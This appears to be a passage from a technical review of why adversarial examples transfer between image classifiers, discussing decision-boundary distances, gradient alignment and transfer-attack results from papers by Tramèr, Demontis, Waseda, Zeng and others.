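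It is also unclear how often the extreme-logit rule would apply to transfer attacks. Ozbulak and colleagues inspected the logits of the same model they attacked. In a transfer attack, the attacker raises the margin on the source model, but the defender can inspect only the victim's logits. An example with an extreme logit on the source may have an ordinary one on the victim and still be misclassified.

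## Measuring the gap between two models' boundaries

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) located two models' boundaries by moving away from an image in a straight line and recording where each model's prediction changed. The experiments with kappa and with forensic detectors controlled the source model's margin or the length of the perturbation, but did not locate the victim's boundary.

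### Distances along three directions

Tramèr and colleagues started from a test image $x$ and moved along a vector $u$ of length 1. They chose $u$ in three ways:

- The legitimate direction points to the nearest test image with a different label.
- The adversarial direction points to an adversarial example made on the source model.
- The random direction points to an image with uniformly random pixels that the model puts in a different class from $x$.

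For a model $f$, they define the minimum distance along $u$ as the first point at which the label changes:

$$D_u(f, x) = \min\{ s > 0 : f(x + s\,u) \neq f(x) \}$$

The inter-boundary distance between two models is the difference between their minimum distances along the same line:

$$G_u(f_1, f_2, x) = \big| D_u(f_1, x) - D_u(f_2, x) \big|$$

The name "minimum distance" is a little misleading because it refers to the distance to the first crossing along one chosen line, which can be much longer than $d(x)$, the shortest distance to the boundary in any direction.

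The line search for the boundary crossing moves outward from the image in steps of 0.05 until the label changes. It can overstate the distance by up to 0.05, and it could miss a misclassified region thinner than that.

They compared logistic regression (a linear classifier), a support vector machine, and a fully connected neural network on MNIST. They measured distances in the $L_2$ norm and averaged them over the test set. For logistic regression and the neural network, they took the adversarial direction from the $L_2$ version of the fast gradient method, which moves the image along the loss gradient instead of its sign.

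The boundary was closest to the image in the adversarial direction and farthest in the random one. In all three directions, the gap between two models' boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to the source's boundary for most pairs of models. With logistic regression as the source, for example, its boundary was about 4 from the image in the legitimate direction, and the other models' boundaries were within 1 of that boundary. Tramèr and colleagues got similar results with the $L_1$ norm and on DREBIN, a dataset of Android malware.

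The support vector machine was an exception, with much larger gaps in the adversarial direction when it was the source. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that their implementation was the cause, because it trained a separate classifier to distinguish each digit from the rest, which changed the problem the attack had to solve.

### Why overshooting helps

Tramèr and colleagues then measured the gap between the boundaries of two neural networks, once with an undefended victim and once with a victim that had gone through adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. The source was undefended both times. Its boundary was 1.64 away on average in the adversarial direction. They compared these distances with a perturbation of length 5.

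| Victim | Mean distance to source boundary | Mean gap | Sum | Left over from 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 1.64 | 0.32 | 1.96 | 3.04 |
| Adversarially trained | 1.64 | 0.63 | 2.27 | 2.73 |

An attacker who stops at the source model's boundary fails to cross the victim's boundary whenever the victim's is farther out. Making the perturbation about 20% longer covers the average gap to the undefended victim's boundary, and making it about 38% longer covers the gap to the defended victim's. A perturbation of length 5 goes 3.36 past the source's boundary, which is roughly ten times the first gap and five times the second. Adversarial training doubled the gap, but not by enough to stop an attack of this size.

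This fits the jump in errors that Szegedy and colleagues saw when they lengthened the perturbations in their minimum-distance digit examples from an $L_2$ length of about 1.7 to 2.8. The new examples nearly always fooled the network with different layer sizes, which is expected if its boundary was usually a few tenths farther out than the original network's. They fooled the network trained on other data less than half the time, so the gap was probably larger for that network.

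Individual images can also differ widely from these averages. On any one image, the distance to the victim's boundary is at most the distance to the source's boundary plus the gap, so the mean distance to the undefended victim's boundary was at most 1.96. A mean of 1.96 is consistent with up to 39% of images ($1.96/5$) having a victim boundary at a distance of 5 or more. The actual share was probably much smaller, since fast-gradient examples of length 5 transferred about 95% of the time between two similar fully connected networks.

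The absolute value also hides which model's boundary is farther away. If the source's boundary is at 1.64 and the gap is 0.32, the victim's boundary could be at 1.96 or 1.32. An example that barely fools the source would fail on the victim in the first case and transfer in the second. The published averages don't separate these cases. They also don't measure what happens after the first crossing, where the line may re-enter the correct region, as Li and colleagues suspected of some of their high-margin forensic examples.

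### Does a smaller gap predict more transfer?

Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, tested whether models share more adversarial examples when their boundaries are closer together. They measured the gap in the same way, along the source's loss gradient, and averaged it over 1,000 images that every model classified correctly. The datasets were CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and STL-10 (larger colour photographs), each with ten classes.

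For each source model, Waseda and colleagues chose victim models that ranged from very similar to quite different. Some had a different architecture. Others had the same architecture and started training from the same or different random weights, and a few were the source model at an earlier stage of training. The team attacked the source with the fast gradient method and with ten-step PGD, and kept only the examples that fooled it. They then sorted the victim's answers into three groups: correct, the same wrong class as the source (a "same mistake"), and some other wrong class (a "different mistake").

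The correlation between the boundary gap and the rate of same mistakes was below −0.90 in every case plotted in the main text of *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. The rate of same mistakes correlated with the overall transfer rate at above 0.99, and most transferred examples were same mistakes. The supplement also plots the gap directly against the transfer rate for CIFAR-10.

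Some of this correlation follows from how the gap was measured. Waseda and colleagues measured it along the same line that a fast-gradient attack follows, so the attack fools the victim whenever its perturbation is longer than the distance to the victim's boundary, unless the line has re-entered the correct region. The results for PGD and targeted attacks are more informative, because PGD's path can bend away from that line and targeted attacks follow a different gradient. The CIFAR-10 plots have only seven victims per source, and including early versions of the source probably makes a strong correlation easier to get.

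The supplement also has results for two minimum-distance attacks, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool. Their examples hardly transferred. They didn't even fool an earlier version of the source model, taken after 80 of its 100 epochs (passes through the training data). If the victim's boundary were equally likely to be on either side of the source's, about half of the examples just past the source's boundary should transfer. They probably don't because the attack looks for the direction in which the source's boundary is unusually close. Another model's boundary tends to be farther away in that direction, even if the two models are equally robust overall.

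A small gap didn't guarantee that both models would choose the same wrong class. With targeted fast-gradient attacks on STL-10, about 20% of examples caused different mistakes even when the two networks had the same architecture and the same initial weights. Larger perturbations made both models choose the same wrong class more often, but the rate of different mistakes stayed nearly constant or rose. Waseda and colleagues suggest that an adversarial example can contain faint patterns associated with several classes, and that the models weight those patterns differently. The gap describes only the first boundary an example crosses in each model when it leaves the correct region, not the boundaries between wrong classes beyond it.

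### Transfer in one direction but not the other

In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) object that similar boundaries can't fully explain transfer, because similarity is symmetric and transfer isn't. They attacked pre-trained ImageNet networks with five steps of the iterative sign method, changing each pixel value by at most 15 out of 255. They used 5,000 images that all the networks classified correctly.

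| Models A and B | Transfer from A to B | Transfer from B to A |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 and VGG-13 | 58.7% | 15.9% |
| ResNet-101 and VGG-13 | 41.6% | 10.8% |
| ResNet-18 and VGG-13 | 58.0% | 26.8% |
| ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 | 49.2% | 63.8% |
| VGG-13 and VGG-16 | 90.7% | 91.1% |

(For VGG-13 to DenseNet-121 their text gives 19.1%, which is the figure for the one-step attack.)

The asymmetry also appears on MNIST. One-step examples from a network with no hidden layers fooled a network with eight hidden layers 64.4% of the time, while examples from the eight-layer network fooled the one with no hidden layers 31.2% of the time.

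*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) also reports asymmetric transfer among 18 ImageNet models, but the VGG networks were the best sources there and the worst in Wu and colleagues' tests. Wu and colleagues used VGG networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, and this may partly explain the disagreement. In any case, the asymmetry doesn't seem to be a fixed property of the architectures.

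The objection works against any account that gives each pair of models a single similarity score, but not against the distances that Tramèr and colleagues measured, because the adversarial direction depends on which model is the source. Swapping the models changes the line along which the gap is measured, and can therefore change the gap.

Suppose that A and B are linear classifiers, that the shortest distance from some image to the decision boundary is 3 for A and 1 for B, and that the cosine of the angle between their gradients is 0.5. An attacker who moves in A's steepest direction approaches B's boundary half as fast per unit of length as one who moves in B's steepest direction, so the distance to B's boundary doubles from 1 to 2. Likewise, moving in B's steepest direction doubles the distance to A's boundary from 3 to 6.

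| Direction | Distance to A's boundary | Distance to B's boundary | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steepest for A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Steepest for B | 6 | 1 | 5 |

With a budget of 5, the example made on A fools B, but the example made on B doesn't fool A. The boundaries and the angle between them are the same in both attacks. The results differ because A's boundary is farther from the image, so a model with distant boundaries can be both a good source of adversarial examples and hard to fool.

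This shows that boundaries could explain the asymmetry, but not that distance caused it in the ImageNet networks, where Wu and colleagues didn't measure distances. They suspect noise in the source's gradient, which would send the attack in directions that affect only the source. To reduce the noise, they averaged the gradient over 20 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each step. The ordinary attack used 100 steps, so that both attacks computed 100 gradients per image. Transfer from VGG-13 to DenseNet-121 rose from 24% to 49%, and transfer in the other direction rose from 62% to 82%. The networks and the budget hadn't changed, so the improvement must have come from the choice of perturbation, but a large asymmetry remained.

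*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) answers the objection by considering one image and one adversarial example at a time, instead of the overall similarity of two models. Whether an example transfers from A to B then has no bearing on whether a different example transfers from B to A. This is correct but nearly restates the definition of transfer, since an example fools the victim exactly when it lies in a region the victim misclassifies. To predict transfer, an attacker would still need to know roughly where the victim's boundary is.

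### Accurate models with different weaknesses

Tramèr and colleagues also asked whether transfer is unavoidable. They considered the hypothesis that if two models are accurate on a task and each is vulnerable to adversarial examples, examples made on one will fool the other. If this were true, a model could resist transferred examples only if it also resisted attacks from someone who can read its weights.

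They first found a setting in which a form of the hypothesis holds. The task was to tell handwritten threes from sevens. The attack, which used no model, computed the average image of each digit and moved each image a distance of 4 along the difference between the two averages, towards the other digit.

| Model | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
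| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

Their explanation treats each model as a linear classifier applied to a set of features, $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x) + b$, where the sign of $f(x)$ gives the class. In a neural network, $\phi$ stands for every layer but the last. The attack can succeed if two conditions hold:

1. The weights $w$ point roughly along the difference between the class averages in feature space. All four models met this condition, and any linear or quadratic model that didn't had low accuracy.
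2. Moving the image along the difference between the average images also moves its features mostly along the difference between the average features. The convolutional network didn't meet this condition, although it still misclassified 24% of the shifted images.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that under these conditions the shifted examples fool the model with non-zero probability. The guarantee is weak, but it gives a reason why different kinds of model would share a vulnerable direction. The direction comes from the data, and an accurate model can hardly avoid using it.

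They then changed the data so that the models could rely on different features. Ordinary fast-gradient examples of length 4 transferred between the linear and quadratic models more than 60% of the time. In the modified dataset, two pixels near the centre of each image carried a hidden signal. The pixels had opposite signs in a three and the same sign in a seven, so their product identified the digit perfectly. A quadratic model can compute that product, but a linear model can't, and neither pixel alone carries any information about the digit.

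Both models were still easy to fool, but by different changes. Ordinary fast-gradient examples fooled the linear model, while changing the signs of the central pixels fooled the quadratic model. Neither change transferred to the other model, and an attacker had to combine them to fool both.

This refutes the hypothesis as a general rule, since two models can be accurate and vulnerable without sharing adversarial examples. It doesn't refute the explanation based on distance, because a perturbation confined to two pixels doesn't bring the image near the linear model's boundary, however far it goes past the quadratic model's. The example is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real dataset behaves this way.

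### Counting the directions that lead across the boundary

Overshooting also gives the attacker a wider choice of directions. Tramèr and colleagues looked for as many mutually perpendicular perturbations as possible that each fooled the source model within a fixed $L_2$ budget $\epsilon$. If the loss must increase by $\gamma$ before the model makes a mistake, each perturbation $r$ must satisfy $r \cdot \nabla_x J \geq \gamma$, by the same linear approximation that the fast gradient sign method uses.

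Their lemma says how many can do so. Let $g$ be any vector in $n$ dimensions and $\alpha$ a number between 0 and 1. The largest number of perpendicular vectors $r_i$ of length at most 1 that satisfy $g \cdot r_i \geq \alpha \|g\|_2$ is

$$k = \min\left\{ \left\lfloor \frac{1}{\alpha^2} \right\rfloor, n \right\}$$

The upper limit follows from Pythagoras' theorem. The squared components of $g$ along perpendicular directions add up to at most $\|g\|_2^2$. Each vector accounts for at least a fraction $\alpha^2$ of that total, so there can be at most $1/\alpha^2$ vectors. To reach the limit, one rotates $k$ perpendicular axes until $g$ makes the same angle with all of them. Each axis then has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{k}$ with $g$. For example, 25 perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of 0.2 with the gradient.

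In the attack, $g$ is the loss gradient and $\alpha = \gamma / (\epsilon \|\nabla_x J\|_2)$, which gives

$$k \approx \left( \frac{\epsilon \, \|\nabla_x J\|_2}{\gamma} \right)^2$$

(The paper prints the ratio for $\alpha$ upside down, which would imply that a larger budget gives fewer directions.) If the loss is close to linear, $\gamma / \|\nabla_x J\|_2$ is the distance to the boundary along the gradient, so $k$ is roughly the square of the ratio of the budget to that distance. A budget of twice the distance gives about four directions, and a budget of five times the distance gives about 25.

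Tramèr and colleagues used a budget of 5 on MNIST. They tried several values of $\gamma$ and kept the one that gave the most successful perturbations. They also drew random perturbations of length 5 from the fully connected source's successful directions, and ran a similar test on the convolutional pair.

| | Fully connected networks | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Directions that fooled the source, on average | 44.28 | 15.18 |
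| Of these, directions that also fooled the victim | 24.87 | 2.24 |
| Random mixtures that fooled the source | 99% | 80% |
| Random mixtures that fooled the victim | 89% | 63% |

The average for the fully connected network is much higher than the linear estimate, which gives only nine directions for a boundary at 1.64 and a budget of 5. The source network here was shallower than the one that gave the 1.64 figure, and a few very vulnerable images, with over 200 directions each, pull up the average. The count fell sharply for the convolutional networks, where only about one direction in seven transferred.

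Another method tested by Tramèr and colleagues searched only the region around the image in which the network is exactly linear. It found an adversarial example on the source model for 93% of the images, but only 17% of these examples transferred, compared with about 95% for the fast gradient method. They note that this kind of search may find smaller perturbations, so its examples probably did not go as far past the source model's boundary.

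The figure of about 25 is better read as a count of different successful perturbations than as a measured dimension. After constructing the perpendicular vectors, Tramèr and colleagues clipped the altered images to the legal pixel range, which changes the directions of the perturbations. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, repeated the construction for 100 MNIST images and found that no pair of vectors remained exactly perpendicular. The perturbations still fooled the networks, and vectors don't have to be perpendicular to span a space of many dimensions, but the lemma no longer applies exactly to the clipped perturbations.

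### Boundary distances in many dimensions

Paiton and colleagues avoided clipping by making the pixel limits part of the search. They looked for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on. On CIFAR-10 they stopped after finding 50 directions for each of 100 test images. The distance to the boundary grew slowly, mostly over the first few directions.

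Their accuracy figures show how much this depends on the dataset. Each row below gives the accuracy after a perturbation of the stated $L_2$ length along the nearest, second and fifth directions.

| Dataset and training | Length | Nearest | Second | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.25 | 1.9% | 4.8% | 7.6% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 1 | 36.3% | 54.5% | 65.4% |
| MNIST, ordinary | 2 | 1.8% | 18.3% | 83.5% |
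| MNIST, adversarial | 4 | 0.6% | 9.5% | 65.8% |

For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, a perturbation long enough to cross the boundary in the nearest direction nearly always crossed it in the fifth-nearest as well. On MNIST it usually didn't. The search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the MNIST images, probably because most pixels in a digit image are already close to black or white and can change only one way. An attacker on CIFAR-10 seems to have many more directions in which a short perturbation crosses the source model's boundary. Tramèr and colleagues measured their distances and counts for images on MNIST, so these results may not carry over to photographs.

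Paiton and colleagues also sampled random directions between the ones they had found, and the boundary was usually close there too. They could include only crossings inside the legal pixel range, and for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, as few as 40% of the sampled directions had one. The missing crossings are outside that range, so the reported distances are probably too short on average.

Adversarial training made a much larger difference in Paiton and colleagues' experiments than Tramèr and colleagues had reported. On MNIST, a perturbation of length 2 toward the nearest boundary reduced accuracy to 1.8% for the ordinary network and 69% for the adversarially trained one. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Tramèr and colleagues measured the defended network along a direction chosen for an undefended one, whereas Paiton and colleagues searched for each network's own nearest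 boundary. The training procedures may also have differed in strength. But the newer figures make it hard to claim that adversarial training generally leaves the boundary roughly where it was.

Averages over random directions are a poor guide to what an attacker can do. Burfitt and colleagues discuss why distances become less informative in high dimensions, where they tend to concentrate around a single value. If one draws two images of 784 pixels uniformly at random, for instance, they will be about 11.4 apart, with a standard deviation of only 0.24. Almost every random direction is therefore typical, and the few directions with a nearby boundary hardly affect the average. He, Li and Song, in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, measured distances in many directions around adversarial examples as well as ordinary images, and found that the surrounding boundaries looked different.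 Distances measured from the original image, like those of Tramèr and colleagues, may therefore say little about how much room there is around the adversarial one. (Paiton and colleagues criticise the clipping in this study too, since it left the sampled directions unevenly spread.)

Burfitt and colleagues estimated the total size of the boundary rather than measuring individual distances. They sampled points and used the fast gradient sign method to check whether a boundary lay within a small distance of each. The share of points found to be this close is roughly proportional to the boundary's surface volume, the high-dimensional counterpart of surface area. Among convolutional networks trained with different settings, the more accurate ones had smaller boundaries. For fully connected networks, the relationship varied between datasets. The result for convolutional networks may be connected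 to Wu and colleagues' finding that more accurate ImageNet networks tended to be better sources of transferable adversarial examples. Wu and colleagues suggest that accurate models have similar boundaries because they all approximate the true division between the classes. A smaller boundary would leave less room for folds found in only one network, although Burfitt and colleagues didn't compare the positions of two networks' boundaries.

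Paiton and colleagues came closer to such a comparison by training MNIST networks from five different random seeds. An image's distance to the boundary varied less between networks than between images within one network. An image that is easy to push across one network's boundary is therefore likely to be easy to push across another's. However, they didn't test whether a perturbation that works on one network also works on another.

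## Attacks that use the whole perturbation budget

An attacker who can't measure the distance to the victim's boundary can still use the whole perturbation budget to go about as far past the source's boundary as the budget allows. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a formula for how much of such an attack transfers to the victim. They chose maximum-confidence attacks because researchers already widely accepted that high-confidence examples transfer better, partly because of Carlini and Wagner's results with kappa. They didn't run minimum-distance attacks for comparison. Their work instead addresses why two attacks of the same length can transfer very differently.

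### The derivation

Demontis and colleagues worked with two-class problems. The correct label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and a model gives each image a score $f(x)$ whose sign is the predicted label. Their loss, $\ell(x) = -y f(x)$, is negative when the prediction is correct, zero on the decision boundary and positive when the prediction is wrong. The attacker maximises the source model's loss $\ell_s$ over all perturbations $\delta$ with an $L_2$ norm of at most $\epsilon$.

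They define the transferability of an example as the victim's loss at the altered image, $\ell_v(x + \delta)$. This is a matter of degree, unlike a transfer rate. The derivation has three steps:

1. Treat the victim's loss as a straight line near the image, so that $\ell_v(x+\delta) \approx \ell_v(x) + \delta \cdot \nabla \ell_v(x)$.
2. Treat the source's loss in the same way. The best perturbation then points along the source's gradient and uses the whole budget, $\delta = \epsilon \, \nabla \ell_s / \|\nabla \ell_s\|_2$.
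3. Put this perturbation into the first expression.

The victim's loss then rises by

$$\Delta \ell_v \approx \epsilon \, \|\nabla \ell_v\|_2 \, R, \qquad R = \frac{\nabla \ell_s \cdot \nabla \ell_v}{\|\nabla \ell_s\|_2 \, \|\nabla \ell_v\|_2}$$

The last factor, $R$, is the gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two models' loss gradients at the original image. An attacker with access to the victim's weights would follow the victim's gradient and get $R = 1$. Alignment is therefore the fraction of this direct attack's effect that the transferred attack achieves. The transferred attack has no effect on the victim if $R$ is zero and increases the victim's confidence in the correct label if $R$ is negative.

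The gradient norm $\|\nabla \ell_v\|_2$ measures how fast the victim's loss can change per unit of length. It depends on the scale of the victim's scores, just as the logit margin does, so a large gradient doesn't by itself make a model easy to fool. The label changes only when the rise in loss exceeds the victim's starting score for the correct class. Dividing that score by the gradient norm gives $d_v$, the first-order estimate of the victim's distance from its boundary, and the condition for transfer becomes

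$$\epsilon > \frac{d_v}{R}$$

For an $L_\infty$ budget, the attacker uses the sign of each pixel's gradient. A slightly different quantity then replaces the cosine: the share of the victim's total absolute gradient on pixels where the two models' gradients have the same sign, minus the share on pixels where the signs differ.

The formula doesn't explain why separately trained models should be aligned. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos, 2019) proves that transferable adversarial directions exist for linear classifiers and two-layer networks.

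### Two linear classifiers

Suppose the source and the victim are linear models with weight vectors of length 1, and both give an image a score of 2 for the correct class. Because the weight vectors have length 1, each score is also the image's distance from that model's boundary. The attacker moves the image in the direction directly opposite to the source's weight vector. Each unit of movement lowers the source's score by 1 and the victim's by $R$.

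| Length of the change | Source's score | Victim's score, alignment 0.8 | Victim's score, alignment 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| 2.1 | −0.1 | 0.32 | 1.79 |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.75 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.4 | 1.7 |
| 20 | −18 | −14 | 0 |

At an alignment of 0.8, a minimum-distance attack that stops at a distance of 2.1 fools the source model but not the victim, whose boundary is 2.5 away in the direction of the attack. A perturbation of length 3 fools both models. It ends 1 past the source's boundary and 0.4 past the victim's, measured perpendicular to each boundary.

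At an alignment of 0.1, the victim's boundary is at a distance of 20, so a modest overshoot doesn't reach it. For comparison, turning a 28 by 28 pixel digit image from all black to all white is a change of length 28.

### Measurements on handwritten digits

Demontis and colleagues tested their analysis on MNIST images of eights and nines. They trained the source and victim models on separate sets of 5,900 images, attacked 1,000 test images and repeated the whole experiment ten times. The attack increased the source model's loss until the loss stopped rising, within $L_2$ budgets from 0 to 5.

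They used five kinds of model with gradients: linear support vector machines (SVMs), SVMs with curved boundaries, logistic regression, ridge regression (another linear classifier) and neural networks with two hidden layers of 50 neurons. Each kind had a weakly and a strongly regularised version. Regularisation is a training penalty that keeps the model simple. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, were additional victims.

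The weakly regularised neural network is a convenient test of the formula because, with the victim fixed, only the budget and the alignment vary. The percentages below are the network's error rates on the altered images. Its error rate on the original images was about 1%.

| Source | Alignment | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge, weakly regularised | 0.21 | 3% | 8% | 57% |
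| Linear SVM, weakly regularised | 0.28 | 3% | 12% | 71% |
| Logistic, strongly regularised | 0.51 | 8% | 43% | 99% |
| Neural network, weakly regularised | 0.65 | 11% | 60% | 100% |
| Linear SVM, strongly regularised | 0.67 | 13% | 68% | 100% |
| The victim itself (direct attack) | 1 | 31% | 90% | 100% |

Error rates rise with the budget in every row and with alignment in every column until they reach 100%. The strongly regularised linear SVM was a slightly better source of adversarial examples than a second neural network of the same type as the victim, so having a similar architecture mattered less than the direction of the gradient.

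The formula also predicts that a long perturbation with poor alignment does as well as a short one with good alignment if the budget times the alignment is the same. This was roughly true. The weakly regularised SVM with a budget of 5 has a product of 1.40 and caused 71% errors, while the strongly regularised one with a budget of 2 has a product of 1.34 and caused 68%. The prediction is less accurate for products near 1, where the ridge source with a budget of 5 caused 57% errors, the logistic source with a budget of 2 caused 43%, and the direct attack with a budget of 1 caused 31%. In that range, extra length increased the error rate more than the formula predicts.

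Across all pairs of models with gradients, alignment had a correlation of 0.91 with the ratio of the victim's error under transfer to its error under direct attack, at a budget of 1. Its correlation with the similarity between the perturbations computed on the two models was 0.99. The second correlation is less impressive than it looks, because a linear model's perturbation is the gradient scaled to the budget, apart from the limits on pixel values. The pairs also share the same ten models, so they are not independent tests.

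### Simpler models make better sources

The strongly regularised version was the better source for all five kinds of model. With a budget of 2, the average error it caused was 10 to 47 percentage points higher. Demontis and colleagues tested the difference for statistical significance at a budget of 1 for each kind of model. They report $p < 0.01$ with ten repeats, which requires the same version to have caused more error in every repeat. The advantage didn't depend on a large training set, since a strongly regularised linear SVM trained on a fifth of the images still caused a 64% error rate, compared with 69% for one trained on all of them.

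For the linear SVMs, how easily an attack fooled the source did not predict how well it transferred. Direct attacks with a budget of 1 fooled the weakly regularised SVM on 96% of images and the strongly regularised one on 19%. But examples made on the weakly regularised SVM caused 5% errors on average across the ten victims that have gradients, compared with 17% for examples made on the strongly regularised SVM.

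This is consistent with the alignment measurements. Two weakly regularised SVMs trained on different images had an alignment of only 0.14, whereas two strongly regularised ones had 0.88. Weak regularisation leaves the boundary close to the images, but its direction depends heavily on the training images. An attack can therefore cross that boundary easily and go well past it without getting much closer to another model's boundary.

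Regularising a victim, by contrast, protects it. Within each kind of model, the strongly regularised version had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under direct attack. For the SVMs with curved boundaries, Demontis and colleagues report a gradient size of 0.16 and an error rate of 17% at a budget of 1 with weak regularisation, compared with 0.08 and 10% with strong regularisation. The link between gradient size and errors doesn't hold across different kinds of model. Weakly regularised logistic regression had the largest gradients but wasn't the most vulnerable, which is to be expected if the models' scores are on different scales.

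Demontis and colleagues also measured how much the source's loss at an attacked image varied when they retrained the source on different samples of data. Attacks transferred worse from sources with more variable losses. They argue that an attack on an unstable source may settle on a peak in the loss that exists only in that one trained model. The formula doesn't include this variability, which is probably not a separate cause from alignment, since a source whose loss changes with every training sample is unlikely to stay aligned with a victim trained on other data.

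The derivation does not cover random forests, which have no gradients, yet they were the easiest models to fool at small budgets, with errors of 43% to 54% at a budget of 1. Demontis and colleagues found trees that split on whether a single pixel exceeded 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an attack that raised one such pixel from 0 to 0.028 changed the output. In their Android malware tests, alignment again predicted transfer, though less closely (a correlation of 0.69), and random forests were much harder to fool.

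### Where the straight line fails

The derivation treats both losses as linear over the whole perturbation. Demontis and colleagues say that this holds for small perturbations, and for larger ones if the model is linear or only slightly curved. Strongly regularised digit classifiers fit that description fairly well, but deep networks often don't. This matters for overshooting, which involves long perturbations.

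The theory in *TRS* (2021) puts a limit on the error. Suppose that the victim's gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved, so that $\beta = 0$ for a linear model. The straight-line estimate of the loss can then be wrong by up to $\beta \epsilon^2 / 2$. The gain in the formula grows in proportion to $\epsilon$, but this possible error grows with its square, and the two are equal at

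$$\epsilon = \frac{2 R \, \|\nabla \ell_v\|_2}{\beta}$$

Beyond this length, the formula can't guarantee that the attack raises the victim's loss, and this length is shorter for poorly aligned models. Low alignment is therefore weak evidence that an attack will fail. *TRS* describes an extreme case in which two models' boundaries run arbitrarily close together but their gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere, because the boundaries are full of small folds. Its theorems guarantee low transfer only when the gradients are nearly perpendicular and both models are smooth. Its method for training groups of models enforces both conditions, and both contributed to the group's robustness in experiments.

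*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) reports that adversarial training makes a source model smoother but less aligned with its victims, and conjectures that the balance between smoothness and alignment determines how well its examples transfer. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) points out another problem with using one cosine for adversarially trained networks. They barely respond to many pixels, but the cosine counts every pixel as active. The paper instead maps which pixels an attacker can use, regardless of the exact size of the gradient there.

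### Gradients near the boundary

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) observed that on ImageNet, the gradients of different models are close to perpendicular at the original image. Tramèr and colleagues found that different models' boundaries lie close together. Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2023) started from that finding in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging Decision Boundary Information* and asked whether the models agree more at their boundaries.

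Their boundary-fitting attack changes how the iterative sign method computes each step:

1. Add random noise to the current image, large enough that it can push the image into another class.
2. Multiply the noise by 0.6, up to five times, until the source gives the correct label again. The result should be a point just inside the correct region.
3. Compute the source's loss gradient at that point.
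4. Repeat this for 20 random directions, average the gradients and take a step along the sign of the average.

Using Inception v3 as the source, they compared the resulting gradients with those of two victim models, Inception v4 and an Inception-ResNet trained on adversarial examples from several models.

| Where they took the source's gradient | Cosine with Inception v4 | Cosine with the defended network |
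|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.016 | 0.0021 |
| One boundary point | 0.018 | 0.0026 |
| Average of 20 boundary points | 0.023 | 0.0030 |

The cosine rose by over 40% for both victims but remained tiny. Only part of the increase came from moving to the boundary. For Inception v4, a single boundary point raised the cosine by 12.5%, and the rest of the increase came from averaging. These cosines also differ from the alignment in the formula because Zeng and colleagues took the victim's gradient at the victim's own boundary, so the two gradients were taken at different points.

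They then measured the distance to the victim's decision boundary along the direction of each attack's first step, using the $L_\infty$ norm on pixel values from 0 to 255. For Inception v4, the average distance was 39.6 along the ordinary gradient direction and 21.2 along the boundary-fitting direction. Both are larger than the attack's budget of 16, but they are averages, and the attack recomputes its direction at each of its ten steps.

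These distances also show how badly the linear formula can fail on photographs. If Inception v4 were linear, a cosine of 0.016 between the two gradients would put its boundary about 60 times farther away along the source's gradient than along its own. In one-step attacks, the boundary was on average 33.8 away along its own gradient and only about 17% farther along the source's. At these distances, the gradient at the original image evidently does little to predict where the boundary lies in either direction.

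The attack worked well. The table gives success rates on 1,000 ImageNet images with Inception v3 as the source. The averages cover five other convolutional networks, whereas the published averages also include the source. With momentum, each step keeps part of the direction of the earlier steps.

| Attack | Fooled the source | Fooled the victims, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative sign method with momentum | 100% | 45% |
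| Boundary fitting, no momentum | 98.9% | 56% |
| Variance tuning with momentum | 100% | 68% |
| Feature-importance attack with momentum | 96.4% | 78% |
| Boundary fitting with momentum | 99.1% | 86% |

All five attacks had the same budget, so budget can't explain the differences in their success on the victims. Higher success on the source can't either. With Inception-ResNet v2 as the source, adding boundary fitting to the momentum attack lowered its success on the source from 99.4% to 95.6% but raised its average success on the victims from 51% to 86%.

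The strongest version of the attack had an average success rate of 63% against eleven defended models, compared with 48% for the best competing method. But about 90% of its examples failed against three of those defences, which clean up the network's internal signals. Zeng and colleagues also used examples made on Inception v3 to attack ten transformers, a different family of image classifiers. Boundary fitting doubled the momentum attack's success rate against the transformers, from 28% to 56%.

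It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the boundary. The method resembles the gradient averaging of Wu and colleagues, who also used the cosine between source and victim gradients to check that averaging over noisy copies helps. Zeng and colleagues didn't try their attack with 20 noisy points kept away from the boundary. Variance tuning is a partial control because it also samples 20 nearby points, and it did clearly worse, but it uses the samples differently. Zeng and colleagues also found that transfer peaked at a shrinking factor of 0.6 and fell when the points were nearer to the image or farther out, but changing that factor also changes the amount of noise. And if the noise doesn't change the label, the rule accepts a point that may be nowhere near the boundary.

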